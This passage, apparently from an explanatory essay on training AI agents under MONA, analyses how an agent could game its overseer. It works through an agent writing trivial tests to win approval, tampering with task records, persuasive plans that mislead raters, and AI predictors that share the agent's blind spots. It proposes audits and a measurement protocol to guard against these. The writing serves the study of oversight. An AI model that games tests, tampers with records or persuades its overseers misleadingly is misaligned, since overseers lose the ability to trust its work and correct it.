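The invented scores from the coding example show how quickly this could happen. Thorough tests start with an approval of 0.9, and the honest program passes 60% of them. Trivial tests start at 0.8, and the program passes them all. Suppose the agent tries both kinds, and the overseer then moves each score a quarter of the way towards the recorded pass rate. Approval of thorough tests falls to

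$$0.9+0.25\times(0.6-0.9)=0.825$$

and approval of trivial tests rises to

$$0.8+0.25\times(1.0-0.8)=0.85$$

After one update to the overseer, the next run would reward the hack. Updating less often would delay this but would also give the agent more time to exploit the overseer's other mistakes. There seems to be no published test of this design with an overseer that learns from results.

Developers could address the faulty record directly by auditing a random sample of the agent's completed tasks. Auditors would check the tasks by means the agent could not influence, and overseers would see only the audited results. In the coding example, auditors could run each program on hidden tests. If the program that passed the trivial tests passed only 10% of the hidden ones, approval of trivial tests would fall to 0.625 instead of rising.

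Overseers would still learn the wrong lesson from any tampering the auditors miss. If 4% of the sampled tasks involve tampering and auditors catch three-quarters of them, 1% of the sample misleads the overseers, and those cases would be the best hidden. Thorough audits are expensive, and checking a research project could take longer than the project itself. Farquhar and colleagues had reliable tests in their coding experiment but used them only to measure the agent, not to teach the overseer, so this design also seems to be untested.

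Practice on outside cases is the safest way to start because the overseer doesn't see the agent's results. Audited samples could then show where the agent's plans differ from the practice cases. Using unaudited results to update between runs looks hard to justify for any task where the agent can affect the record.

### Handing the forecast to a market or another AI

Developers could also leave the forecasts to a skilled forecaster, and AI systems are now strong candidates. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they led by 20 points.

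Anyone can check the answers to these questions later, and the bots did not have to judge plans an AI had written to win their approval. The tie shows that an AI can forecast public events about as well as professionals, but not that it can resist a persuasive plan.

A good forecaster can also accurately predict the wrong thing, as in the example of traders who correctly bet that a loan summary hinting at nationality would earn a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues still allow prediction markets as a source of approval, as long as the markets don't use the real outcome of the agent's actions. In a later clarification, the team ruled out asking a person whether they like a highly accurate predictor's forecast of what will happen, because the forecast would carry information about hacks back to the earlier step, much as watching the real outcome would. The team also warned that an overseer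 who delegates to a stronger predictor must worry about whether the predictor serves the overseer's interests.

Traders could instead bet on whether auditors with full access to the code and logs would judge the agent's program useful. Developers could audit a random sample of programs, settle the bets on those, and cancel the other bets. Traders would then profit from spotting hacks that auditors were likely to find. But if traders expected a hack to fool the auditors, they would profit by betting on a favorable judgment, so market prices would reflect the auditors' blind spots.

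An AI predictor might also share blind spots with the agent, especially if both came from the same base model. Mixing several models would help only if they made different mistakes, but the models Tu and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the measurements.

### A protocol for measuring an approval signal

Before training an agent on approval, a developer could measure how well that approval predicts results:

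1. Collect plans from the agent and write each in two versions that propose the same actions. The plain version gives the steps and the known risks, and the persuasive version argues for the plan as strongly as possible.
2. Have different overseers rate the two versions, each stating the probability that the plan will succeed. Record the ratings before anyone carries out a plan.
3. Choose plans to carry out at random, including some that overseers rejected. Run risky ones in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't do real harm, and leave out any that would be dangerous even there.
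4. Have auditors who haven't seen the ratings decide whether each plan succeeded and check for tampering.
5. Compare the ratings with the audited results, separately for the plain and persuasive versions.

The rejected plans in the sample show how many good ones the overseers turn down. Suppose overseers approve 40 of 100 plans on the basis of the plain versions. The developer carries out 32 of the approved plans and 12 of the 60 rejected ones. Auditors count 20 successes among the approved plans and three among the rejected ones. Each approved plan in the sample stands for 1.25 plans and each rejected one for five, so the estimated number of good plans is

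$$20\times1.25+3\times5=25+15=40$$

The overseers therefore rejected about 15 of the 40 good plans, or 38%. Simply counting the successes would give three out of 23, or 13%. The estimate is rough because the sample included only 12 rejected plans, so a real trial would need more of them.

The two versions measure how far wording alone can change approval. If individual ratings vary by about 25 points and the developer collects 100 ratings of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of roughly

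$$25\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}\approx3.5$$

points. That would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the 8.2 points by which AI out-persuaded members of the public in the experiment by Hackenburg's team.

A higher rating for the persuasive version can be correct, because a good argument can draw attention to a real strength. So the developer should also compare the two versions on Brier scores and on how often overseers rate a successful plan above a failed one. If persuasive writing raises ratings but makes both measures worse, the agent could gain approval by misleading the overseer.

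The developer should repeat the test during training with new plans from the agent, because an overseer who judges well at first may do worse once the agent has learned what wins approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that raters made more mistakes about a model's answers after the model was trained than before. Researchers have tried several of these steps separately, but apparently nobody has combined them to test an overseer's approval under MONA.
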